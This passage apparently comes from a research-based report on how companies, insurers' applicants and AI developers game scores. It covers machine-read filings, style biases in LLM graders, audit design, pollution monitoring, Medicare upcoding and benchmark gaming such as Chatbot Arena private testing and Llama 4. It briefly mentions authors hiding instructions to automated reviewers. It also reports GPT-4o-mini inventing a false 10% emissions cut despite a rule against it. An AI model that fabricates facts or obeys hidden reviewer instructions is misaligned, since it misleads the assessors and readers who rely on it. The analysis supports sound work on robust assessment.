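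The result held when Cao and colleagues controlled for forced departures of chief executives, restatements of accounts and restructurings, in case companies had used fewer such words because they had less bad news after the financial crisis. Companies with many machine readers and those with few also followed similar trends until 2011 and then diverged, so the result doesn't look like the continuation of an older trend.

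A harder objection is that companies whose documents are heavily downloaded differ from other companies. They tend to be larger and more actively traded, and they may employ better advisers who read finance research. Comparing each company with itself over time removes permanent differences, but it doesn't rule out a change that reached well-advised companies first. The date is also imprecise because the list had been online since 2009, although only ten papers had cited it before 2011. Even if advisers prompted the change, companies still changed their wording because of a published scoring rule.

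The cuts also fit companies' incentives. Companies about to raise money cut the listed words more, and companies at high risk of being sued cut them less. After 2011, the list also became less useful for predicting share returns. Gaming would have that effect, but so would investors trading on a published pattern until it disappeared.

Avoiding listed words only requires a thesaurus. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of whole sentences, and Cao and colleagues ran a second test with it. Companies whose investors had more AI expertise afterwards reduced the share of sentences that a version of BERT classified as negative. The test covers only 2016 to 2019, but it suggests that a more sophisticated reader doesn't put an end to the response. (Press reports that they cite describe investor relations departments running drafts through similar software before publishing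 them.)

### Company reports since ChatGPT

*How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (2026) reports that 16% of 100 large investors surveyed in May 2026 used AI "all the time" to analyse transcripts of earnings calls. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies now draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or downplay unwelcome information, but it names none of them. Its evidence that this could work is a classroom exercise by Bradford Levy of the University of Chicago. Students may rearrange the sections of an annual report but not rewrite them, and some models then give less attention to the sections in the middle. Other students try to undo the bias.

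*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes between finding a disclosure and using it. A model may quote a footnote perfectly when asked about it, yet fail to consider it when asked whether the company is a good risk. An investor or insurer that tests a model by asking it to find facts in a document can easily miss this weakness.

Companies can also respond by saying less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* compared companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds, who probably use AI more, with other companies. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first group issued fewer voluntary forecasts relative to the second, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. The proposed reason is that a model sometimes invents a forecast for a company that published none, which makes a silent company somewhat harder to tell apart from companies that had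 good news to report. The researchers sent 10,000 queries about forecasts to ChatGPT 3.5 and found that such errors were more likely for companies that had withheld information. The study can't fully rule out another explanation, that AI made business harder to predict at companies in the first group.

Not every response to machine readers is gaming. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon found that misstatements in accounts fell overall as machine readership grew, with no sign that managers had moved them to places machines wouldn't check. This result probably differs from the word-list result because the machines examine different things. A synonym defeats a count of negative words, but a model that looks for implausible combinations of figures is harder to get past without correcting the figures.

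Companies also use language models to write, and the evidence on the effects is mixed. Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a summary by one of the researchers, describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from the risk sections of companies' annual reports. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after ChatGPT's release. Sections with more of them were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive and less specific to the company, and share prices reacted less when they were published. *More Than Human* reports nearly the opposite for earnings calls from 2015 to 2024. AI-generated language was more positive, but markets responded more strongly to the results and analysts' forecasts were more accurate. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead used it less.

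Both findings could be right. Lawyers have long filled risk sections with standard text, and a model can easily produce more of it, whereas a manager who explains things badly may benefit from a clearer script. Calls also include live questions. Irons found in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* that AI-like text increased in managers' prepared remarks but not in their answers, so analysts could still ask about whatever the script left out, which readers of a written risk section can't do. Both studies also depend on software that estimates which sentences a machine wrote.

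Claims based on tone alone deserve less weight. Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting professor, found that management reports from 27 large US companies grew steadily more positive from 2021 to 2024, even when performance fell, according to *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025). The companies may have been writing for algorithms, or corporate style may have changed more generally, and 27 companies are too few to tell which. Cao and colleagues, by contrast, could compare companies that had many machine readers with companies that had few.

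### How much style affects a language model's grade

Unlike a word counter, which applies a fixed rule, a language model grades policies and questionnaire answers by criteria that nobody can state exactly. Researchers have to infer these criteria by changing a text's style and seeing how its grade changes.

Formatting can greatly affect how a language model judges a document. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the models picked the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for people. The human figure is rough because it comes from two people judging 30 pairs. A gap of that size would still matter to a supplier whose customer grades its security policy by machine, because adding bullet points takes little effort.

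Models also favour answers that look informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers about an image. On the original data, the models were right more than 65% of the time, but a judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was the worse one in half the pairs, the models' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

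This result should especially worry assessors, because gaming does the same rebalancing. A grading model may do well on past questionnaires, where detailed answers mostly came from careful suppliers, but do worse once careless suppliers learn to write detailed answers too. Compliance auditors who let a model review screenshots would face a similar problem if the model relies more on the caption than on the picture.

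Style doesn't always affect scores, though. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), a model graded answers to chemistry questions, and length explained at most about 2% of the variation in scores. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of smaller models, but the extra length didn't raise its scores. Chemistry questions often have right answers that a grader can look for, whereas a question like "Describe your approach to vendor risk" doesn't, so the grader has little but the prose to judge.

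A model may also score an answer higher because it cites standards or experts, even irrelevant or invented ones, according to *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025). Security questionnaires make this easy, since a supplier can mention a well-known framework in every answer. Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions to automated reviewers in their documents.

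Models from different companies can also disagree about the same document. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score the same earnings calls and found that the scores diverged. As with security ratings, this makes it harder to tailor a document to every assessor. An assessor could also run two or three models and have a person review the documents they disagree about. Bar-Hava (2025), in *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As*, treats such disagreement as a warning sign in itself. However, if the models share a bias, such as scoring documents with bullet points too favorably, they will agree on the wrong grade.

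### One model writes and another grades

In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) used a language model both to grade corporate climate disclosures and to greenwash them. They took the answers about emissions targets that 1,416 European companies gave in 2022 to CDP, a body that collects voluntary climate disclosures. Of these companies, 147 were on CDP's "A-List" of leading companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in two ways, by giving each a mark from 1 to 5 and by comparing each with 24 others and recording how often it won. Both methods separated A-List companies from the rest fairly well.

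The researchers then had the same model rewrite answers from 100 companies outside the A-List to make them look greener, under three sets of rules. The last two columns give the distance between these companies' scores and the A-List companies' scores. A distance of 0.17 means that scores would have to move by an average of 17% of the scale for the two groups to match.

| What the rewriting model could do | Average mark (1 to 5) | Average win rate | Distance from A-List, marks | Distance from A-List, win rates |
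|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original answer) | 2.96 | 48% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Change the wording, keep the length and facts | 3.20 | 51% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Write more, keep the facts | 3.52 | 59% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Anything | 3.59 | 62% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The results in Chuang and colleagues' table suggest that the grader is less robust than they conclude. They call it quite robust as long as the answers contain no false facts, but better grammar and firmer phrases such as "strongly committed" were enough to close about a third of the gap in marks. When the model could also write more, it closed about four-fifths of the gap, nearly as much as when it could invent achievements, even though the grader had been told to ignore length. Pairwise comparison held up better, losing about half of its gap when the model could write more.

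Some of the gain in the third row came from facts the model sometimes invented, despite the rule against it. The model may also have given higher grades to its own style, since it did both the writing and the grading. GPT-4o-mini was small even by 2024 standards, so a current model might grade more carefully or write more persuasively.

In one answer, a company wrote in broken English that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. When the model rewrote the answer with the length and facts fixed, it corrected the grammar and kept the target. Given more room, it added "advanced energy-efficient technologies" and a commitment to environmental stewardship. With no limits, it added a claim, absent from the original answer, that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction.

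The corrected grammar arguably improves the signal, because an assessor that marked the original down was partly scoring the company's English. The added technologies are padding, and the 10% figure is a false statement that an officer of the company would have to sign.

The weakest answers gained the most, up to about two points, while few rewritten answers scored much above 4. Rewriting therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong answers, so an assessor can't correct for it by subtracting the average increase from every score. Chuang and colleagues didn't rewrite the A-List answers, so leading companies might regain some of their advantage by using a model too, though they have little room to improve because scores seem to level off near 4.

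Mainly the specific facts survive, such as the 25% target. An assessor can protect this information by having its model extract the target, the deadline and the progress so far, and by giving no marks for the surrounding prose. It can also limit the length of answers. In the experiment, holding length fixed removed more than half of the gain in marks and three-quarters of the gain in win rates. A real word limit would do less, because a company with a two-line answer could still pad it to the limit.

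None of this recovers facts that the writing model left out. Chuang and colleagues saw the model replace useful details with platitudes, and Esade describes a similar loss of company-specific detail in risk sections. An honest company that uses a model to save time can therefore produce a less informative document than the clumsy one it would have written itself.

None of these studies covers a language model grading real applicants for insurance, credit or a compliance certificate. The experiments with graders use test questions or old disclosures, and the studies of company reports measure investors' reactions. Chuang and colleagues checked their marks only against CDP's own list, not against emissions. An insurer could cheaply fill part of this gap by having a model rewrite 100 old applications without changing the facts, then counting how many would get a different price.

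## Verification: what to check, how often and with what penalty

An assessor that can't trust a signal can give it less weight or check whether it is true. Checking costs money, but it may be the only remedy for a signal with a maximum score. In an earlier example, raising the pass mark kept out unsound firms. That doesn't work for the question "Do you test your backups?", because no answer scores higher than "yes".

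Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* models such a signal. Sound applicants already have the highest possible value, and unsound applicants can fake that value for less than acceptance is worth to them. Without checks, a fixed pass mark can do no better than accepting or rejecting everyone. A perfect check lets the assessor tell the two groups apart.

### When a fake stops paying

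Their main example is a loan applicant whose score is one point short of the pass mark. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant. If the lender catches it faking, it loses the acceptance and also pays a penalty of 1, so the stakes are 2. The applicant can make up the missing point by earning a credential for 0.6, raising its income for 0.8, faking its income for 0.3, or faking its list of assets for 0.2. The full price of a fake is its cost plus the chance of detection times the stakes:

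| Chance of detection | Price of faking assets | Price of faking income | Price of the credential | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Fakes its assets |
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Fakes its assets |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Breaks even between faking assets and earning the credential |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | Earns the credential |

More generally, if costs are linear (twice the change costs twice as much), checks deter an applicant from faking signal $j$ when

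$$p_j\,\Delta \;\geq\; \min(h, v) - c_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the chance of detection, $\Delta$ the stakes, $h$ the cost of the cheapest honest improvement, $v$ the value of acceptance, and $c_j$ the cost of the fake. The right-hand side is the advantage of faking over the best honest option. For assets it is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a 20% chance of detection is enough. For income, 15% is enough.

The lender has to cover both signals. If it detects 20% of fake asset lists but only 5% of fake incomes, the applicant fakes its income for a total of 0.4. When there are many signals and each applicant can fake a different set of them, finding the best use of a fixed number of checks is computationally intractable in general. If the lender can instead buy unlimited checks at a set price each, there is an efficient method for deterring as much faking as is worth the cost.

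The formula includes $v$ because an applicant can also give up. If an applicant would have to spend 1.5 on honest improvement, faking assets has an advantage of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 over giving up, so the lender needs a 40% chance of detection to deter it. The applicant then withdraws instead of improving.

The assessor can also encourage honesty with a subsidy. If it cuts the cost of the credential from 0.6 to 0.4, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter applicants from falsifying the asset list. Estornell, Chen and colleagues study how audits and fines can steer applicants towards real improvement in *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*. According to Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's summary of that paper, spending part of the audit budget on such subsidies can be worthwhile. The subsidized advisers in the earlier example, who left firms worse off, were different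 because they only made scores cheaper to raise.

The formula also implies that the same company may lie to a customer that never checks and make real improvements for an insurer that does. It assumes that companies know how likely they are to be caught, and that a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. If large lies are easier to detect, a company may do better by telling several small ones across the form.

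### Why some faking should remain

Applicants differ in how much they lose if the assessor catches them. A company that expects to close next year has little to fear from a ban. Suppose that 1,000 applicants each have an advantage of 0.4 from faking, and that their stakes are spread evenly between 1 and 4. A given chance of detection deters only those with enough at stake:

| Chance of detection | Fakers deterred, out of 1,000 | Gain from the last 10 points |
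|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 667 | 667 |
| 30% | 889 | 222 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 111 |

Suppose deterring a faker is worth $1,000 to the assessor and each 10-percentage-point increase in the detection rate costs $150,000. The assessor should then stop at a rate of about 30%, because going to 40% would cost another $150,000 and the additional deterrence would be worth only $111,000. Finding some faking therefore doesn't show that an assessor checks too little.

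Checks also produce false accusations. Suppose 500 of 1,000 applicants are sound, and the other 500 can pass only by faking, at a cost of 0.2 and with stakes of 2. Suppose also that the assessor wrongly flags a sound applicant one-tenth as often as it catches a faker:

| Chance of detection | Sound applicants wrongly rejected | Unsound applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 |
| 20% | 10 | 400 |
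| 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 100% | 50 | 0 |

At 40%, faking is no longer worthwhile, so unsound applicants stay away. Further checking only causes more sound applicants to be rejected. If the penalty were 20 instead of 2, sound applicants would also stop applying once the chance of detection passed 50%, because the expected loss from a false accusation would exceed the value of acceptance.

Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the stakes, so a 4% chance with stakes of 20 deters faking as well as a 40% chance with stakes of 2. Sound applicants lose 40 in total either way, but 20 of them lose 2 each under frequent checks with light penalties, while two lose 20 each under rare checks with heavy penalties. A loss ten times as large may do more than ten times the harm, for example by bankrupting a company.

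Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an assessor that doesn't bear this harm will choose the heaviest penalty allowed and check as little as possible. Cyber insurers nearly do this when they rarely check answers but refuse a whole claim over a false one. A regulator that counts the harm would check more and choose a lighter penalty. In one version of the model, the best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting faking is, so a regulator facing greater temptation should check more and keep the penalty the same.

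### Which applicants to check

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) models lies that take no effort or money to tell, such as a false answer on a form. An assessor knows some facts about each applicant, asks for the rest, and accepts everyone who scores above a pass mark. If the assessor can't audit, it can keep everyone honest only by ignoring the self-reported answers.

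If the assessor can audit some applicants, the best policy is to pick uniformly at random from the *suspicious* ones, meaning those that might have failed if they had answered honestly. An applicant that would have passed on the known facts alone gained nothing by lying, so auditing it would be a waste.

The audit probability is the same for every claim because applicants can lie about any of them without effort, and any lie that gets an applicant past the pass mark is worth the same. If the insurer audits claims about backups less often than claims about staff training, liars will switch to backups. If acceptance is worth 1 and the fine for lying is $c$, the insurer needs an audit rate of at least $1/(1+c)$ to deter lying. An assessor that can audit only 20 of 100 suspicious applications therefore needs a fine of at least four times the value of acceptance. Without a fine, an applicant that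 would otherwise fail has nothing to lose by lying.

This simple policy has two practical difficulties. Working out who is suspicious can be computationally hard if the known facts and the answers are related in complicated ways. When the number of winners is fixed, as with a grant, Estornell and colleagues prove only that randomly auditing the winners comes close to the best policy.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider rewards of different sizes. Suppose an insurer gives discounts for basic, good and excellent security, and a company caught lying has to pay twice the discount it claimed. The insurer can choose its audit rates so that every false claim of "good" or "excellent" is worth the same on average:

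| Claimed security | Discount | Payment if caught | Audit rate that makes a lie worth $1,000 | Audit rate that makes a lie worth $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1,000 | $2,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Good | $2,000 | $4,000 | 25% | 12.5% |
| Excellent | $3,000 | $6,000 | 33.3% | 25% |

The bigger discount needs more audits because companies gain more by falsely claiming it. At the lower audit rates in the last column, companies with basic security lie because lying gets them $1,500 and honesty only $1,000. Companies with good security stay honest because they get $2,000 without lying. Das and colleagues prove that in their model, any lying always comes from the companies entitled to the smallest discounts, and every company entitled to more than a certain amount tells the truth.

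They also assume that a company that does equally well by lying or telling the truth will do whatever is worse for the insurer. At audit rates of exactly 25% and 33.3%, a company with basic security is in this position, so the insurer has to assume that it will lie if that hurts the insurer. Slightly higher rates solve the problem, but any increase could always be smaller, so an exactly optimal policy may not exist. An efficient method can still get as close to the optimum as the insurer likes.

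Das and colleagues find that a heavier penalty can only help the assessor and society. This contradicts the result on false accusations because their model assumes that auditors never make mistakes. A cyber insurer, however, can find that an answer was false without knowing whether the company lied or forgot a server, so the model with false accusations is the better guide for that kind of check. None of these models has been tested against the behaviour of real companies, though the Gujarat experiment shows that repeat measurements, combined with other reforms, can make reports more truthful.

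### How much evidence a check needs

Many assessors ask for figures repeatedly, such as the share of security patches a company installed on time. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a company that files 12 such reports, one every six months. The auditor flags a reported rate $r$ that rests on $n$ cases if it differs from the verified rate $m$ by more than chance would explain:

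$$|r-m| > \epsilon + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

The term $\epsilon$ is any extra tolerance the auditor allows, here zero. The rest is a 95% band, which an honest report should fall outside only about one time in 20. Suppose the company reports that it installed 50% of its patches on time, when the true share was 45%. Whether the auditor flags this false gain of 0.05 depends on the number of cases:

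| Cases behind the report | Band for a single check | Band widened for four checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| 500 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.125 |

The auditor flags a false gain in a report on 1,000 cases but misses the same gain in a report on 100, because it falls within the wider margin of error. A company can exploit this by reporting on one office instead of the whole firm, and it may also leave out the computers in the worst condition. In the simulation, checking more often didn't help, because every check had the same wide margin of error.

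A minimum sample size solves this problem. Burnat and Davidson had the auditor flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases, which caught the shrinking sample at the first check. But a fixed minimum also flags a company with only 80 computers. An auditor could instead ask small companies to report on every case and check that the list is complete.

The last column of the table deals with false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an honest company that faces four checks has about a 19% chance of at least one. The auditor can bring this overall chance back to about 5% by widening the band, but a check of 500 cases would then miss a false gain of 0.05. To catch it, the minimum number of cases would have to be about 625.

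A company can also gain without inventing any figures. It might calculate its patching rate under five defensible definitions and report the highest. In the simulation, this raised the reported rate by 0.045 on average. Under regular checks, the auditor took an average of 2.7 periods to notice with the narrow band and 4.2 with the wide one. Setting the definition before the company sees its results would remove most of the choice.

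The researchers chose the reporting strategies in these simulations in advance, so the results show what a checking rule can miss but not how often companies exploit those gaps.

### Checks that companies can see coming

The evidence on predictable checks is much better for air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of ground monitors to judge whether counties meet limits on particulate matter. Many monitors run only one day in six to save money, on dates the EPA publishes a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

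The air near 1,193 sites that monitored pollution every sixth day contained 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The difference disappeared after a monitor was retired, and it didn't exist at sites with daily monitoring. It's hard to think of anything except the monitoring schedule that would cause this pattern.

The average gap was only 1.6%, but it grew to more than 7% when pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit. When the air had recently been clean, there was almost no gap. Local governments had reason to act when pollution had been high, because the EPA penalizes counties rather than individual factories. They were also about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Zou's data don't show who made most of the cuts in pollution.

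The monitors' readings were accurate in all these cases, since the air really was cleaner on those days, but they didn't represent the rest of the year. Similarly, a company that tidies its systems for the week of an audit gives the auditor accurate but unrepresentative evidence.

More frequent monitoring seems to help. At sites that monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day, so the cheaper schedule saved about $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites.

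Auditors can also keep the dates of their checks secret. If a company knows which four of its 12 reports will be checked, it can falsify the other eight at no risk. If the auditor secretly picks the four at random and always recognizes a false report, a company that falsifies one report has a 33% chance of getting caught. The chance rises to about 75% with three false reports and 97% with six.

The simulation by Burnat and Davidson gave a similar result. The auditor never caught the company inflating its reports when the company knew the audit dates, but caught it in all 30 runs when the dates were secret, even if the company tried to guess them. However, the company kept inflating its reports after being caught, because the simulation included no penalty. An assessor who keeps audit dates secret therefore still has to act on what the audits find.

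Keeping the date of a check secret also doesn't help if the assessed party can recognize the check. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the standard laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on only then, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads. A surprise laboratory test would have given the same misleading result, because the software would have recognized it too. Researchers found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on the road. For a security audit, the equivalent is to test the systems that staff use every day rather than a demonstration account set up for the auditor.

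An auditor can save money by checking rarely at first and more often after a bad result. Burnat and Davidson tried a policy with two scheduled checks in 12 periods, which switched to checking every period once the auditor saw a gap above 0.04. Against a company that inflated every report, the policy halved the misreporting in unchecked periods, compared with four fixed checks. But a company that knew the two scheduled dates reported honestly on them, so the auditor never escalated, and the company got away with more misreporting than it would have under four fixed checks. Escalation therefore works best if the initial checks are unpredictable.

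Escalation didn't help with small samples either. When the company reported on only 100 cases, the auditor saw a gap and escalated to eight checks, but couldn't formally flag any of the reports because each one fell within the wide band.

### Looking for gaming in the data

An assessor with records on many companies can use them to decide where to look. The largest example is probably Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers to cover people who qualify for Medicare, mostly those aged 65 and over. Projected payments for 2026 are $615 billion. Insurers gain from a *high* risk score, because the government pays more for sicker members and bases the score on the diagnoses that each insurer reports.

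Traditional Medicare is a useful comparison because diagnoses there don't affect most payments to doctors and hospitals. Geruso and Layton estimated in *Upcoding* (2020) that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the difference was about 14% in 2024 and projects 10% for 2026. The fall is mainly due to a new scoring model designed to reduce the effect of differences in how insurers record diagnoses.

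Some of the extra diagnoses are fraudulent, and others are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare had no financial reason to write down. MedPAC says it often can't tell the two apart with the available data. But both kinds lead to overpayment, because the payment rates are based on the number of diagnoses that traditional Medicare would record.

The law requires a cut of at least 5.9% in every private plan's risk scores, and the government has never chosen a larger one. MedPAC projects that scores will still be about 4% too high in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion. But Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from a Medicare Advantage advocacy group, cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that puts the figure at only 1.5% to 2%. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* defends MedPAC's estimates against what it calls an advocacy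 campaign. Both sides' figures show that private plans record more diagnoses.

As scoring theory predicts, a uniform cut removes the average inflation but leaves the differences between companies. If two insurers' members would each bring in $10,000 under traditional coding, an insurer that records diagnoses as traditional Medicare does gets $9,410 per member after the cut, while one with scores 20% higher gets about $11,290. The second insurer can spend the difference on extra benefits and attract the first one's customers. MedPAC found that in 2024, eight insurers had scores more than 20% above the traditional level, while 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the cut.

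The government could audit the insurers that inflate their figures most, but it can't identify them from the reported figures alone, as Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Who's Gaming the System?*. Suppose 5% of plan A's members have diabetes and it reports 10%, while 12% of plan B's members have diabetes and it reports about 14%. Plan A inflates more, because it invented half its reported cases, even though plan B reports a higher rate. The government sees only the reported rates, so it can't calculate how much either plan inflates.

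It may still be able to rank them by asking what each plan would have reported about the same people. If plan B had covered plan A's members, it would have reported about 7% instead of 10%, so plan A games more. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts whether a person gets a diagnosis from their age, medical history and other records, and from which plan covers them.
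2. For every pair of plans, use the model to predict how many diagnoses each would report for the same members.
3. Rank the plans by these comparisons, and audit from the top.

Chang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 20 companies, where they knew which gamed most. When the companies' members differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best version of the method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average. A standard method that looks for unusual records found 52%, partly because gaming doesn't look unusual when many companies do it. Auditing the companies that reported the most could be worse than auditing at random, since some honest companies had sicker members. When all the companies had similar members, the new method did no better than the standard one.

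The test on real data is much weaker. Claims from private plans weren't widely available, so the test ranked US states using diabetes diagnoses of 37,893 people in traditional Medicare. States that ranked higher tended to have more for-profit providers, which researchers have long suspected of inflating diagnoses. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, and the test compared the ranking with 104 statistics, so about five would have appeared significant by chance.

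The method also assumes that any difference the records don't explain is due to gaming. A plan would rank high if its doctors were better at finding diabetes, or if its members were sicker in ways the records don't show. A high rank is therefore a reason to check a company's records, but not enough evidence to penalize it. An assessor that uses such a ranking should still audit some companies at random. Otherwise it would never discover the gaming that the ranking misses, and companies could learn to game the ranking too.

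## AI developers and public benchmarks

Companies that build AI models also depend on scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, such as 164 short programming problems, and a *leaderboard* ranks models by their results. These tests measure ability, unlike safety evaluations, which assess what harm a model could do. Customers use the rankings to pick a model, and investors use them to judge developers. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes billions of dollars of investment as depending on the scores of a single leaderboard.

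AI developers often run the benchmark tests on their own models. They game a benchmark when they raise a model's score without making the model more capable. A developer can submit many versions and publish only the best result, train on the test questions, tune the model to graders' tastes, or report the most favorable results and settings.

### Picking the luckiest of several equal models

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model to a leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two answers. Every copy has a true score of 1200. After about 1,200 votes each, the measured scores have a standard error $\sigma$ of about 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest of $N$ scores, the expected result is

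$$\mathbb{E}[\text{published score}] = 1200 + \sigma\, e_N$$

where $e_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Copies submitted | $e_N$ | Expected published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1200 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1208 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1222 |

The developer gains 20 points from 27 copies although none is better than the others. Four times as many votes would halve the gain.

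In practice the versions differ. If their true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will appear about 28 points above average. About 14 of those points reflect a real difference, and the rest are luck that new votes after the release would remove.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, works much like the leaderboard in the example. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks one. Arena then estimates a strength $\pi$ for each model, assuming that model $i$ beats model $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. On its published scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another beats it about 64% of the time.

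*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested many unreleased versions privately and published only the one they preferred. To count the private versions, the researchers collected random contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 to Meta, 10 to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to academic labs. These counts may be wrong because models sometimes misidentify themselves, and Meta's is probably not typical because the company was about to launch Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

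The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. A rough check supports Arena, since the standard error with 3,000 votes is about 6 points and the luckiest of 50 equal models would therefore gain about 14.

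Even a small gain can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a developer who submits twice is exploiting that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

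They also disagree about who could use private testing. Arena says it published its policy in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions, which suggests the old wording left some developers unsure.

Another part of the dispute is mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected that the paper gave open models' share of the data as 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

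Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every version it tests and to cap private versions, for example at three at a time. In the worked example, that cap would reduce the points gained by luck from 20 to about 8. For developers that had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena instead planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. New votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the developer picked a version that pleases Arena's visitors and is no better at anything else.

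### Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that it had "optimized for conversationality", as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. The public could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd a week later, according to The Decoder (2025), though small differences in score separated many of the models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many benchmarks, places the model 15th of 101 at its release.

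Meta's spokesperson said the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimized for chat and also did well on Arena. Arena tightened its policies and replied that Meta should have made the customization clearer. The Verge noted that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the rules.

Meta was also rumoured to have trained the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran its generative AI work, denied this and blamed the uneven quality on software that still needed stabilizing. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. LeCun has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. But *Meta unveils Muse Spark,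 its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) supports his account, reporting that Meta later admitted using specialized versions. Neither account supports the rumour about test questions.

The experimental model probably did please Arena's voters, so its score may have been accurate. But Meta used the score to promote a different product, much as a company might get one subsidiary certified and show the certificate to another subsidiary's customers.

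### Test questions in the training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. This is called *contamination*. It can be deliberate, but careless filtering of the data will also inflate a developer's score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, meaning models that haven't yet had the later training that makes them useful assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, and none of it had appeared in the input. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked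 wrong:

| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a programming test | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
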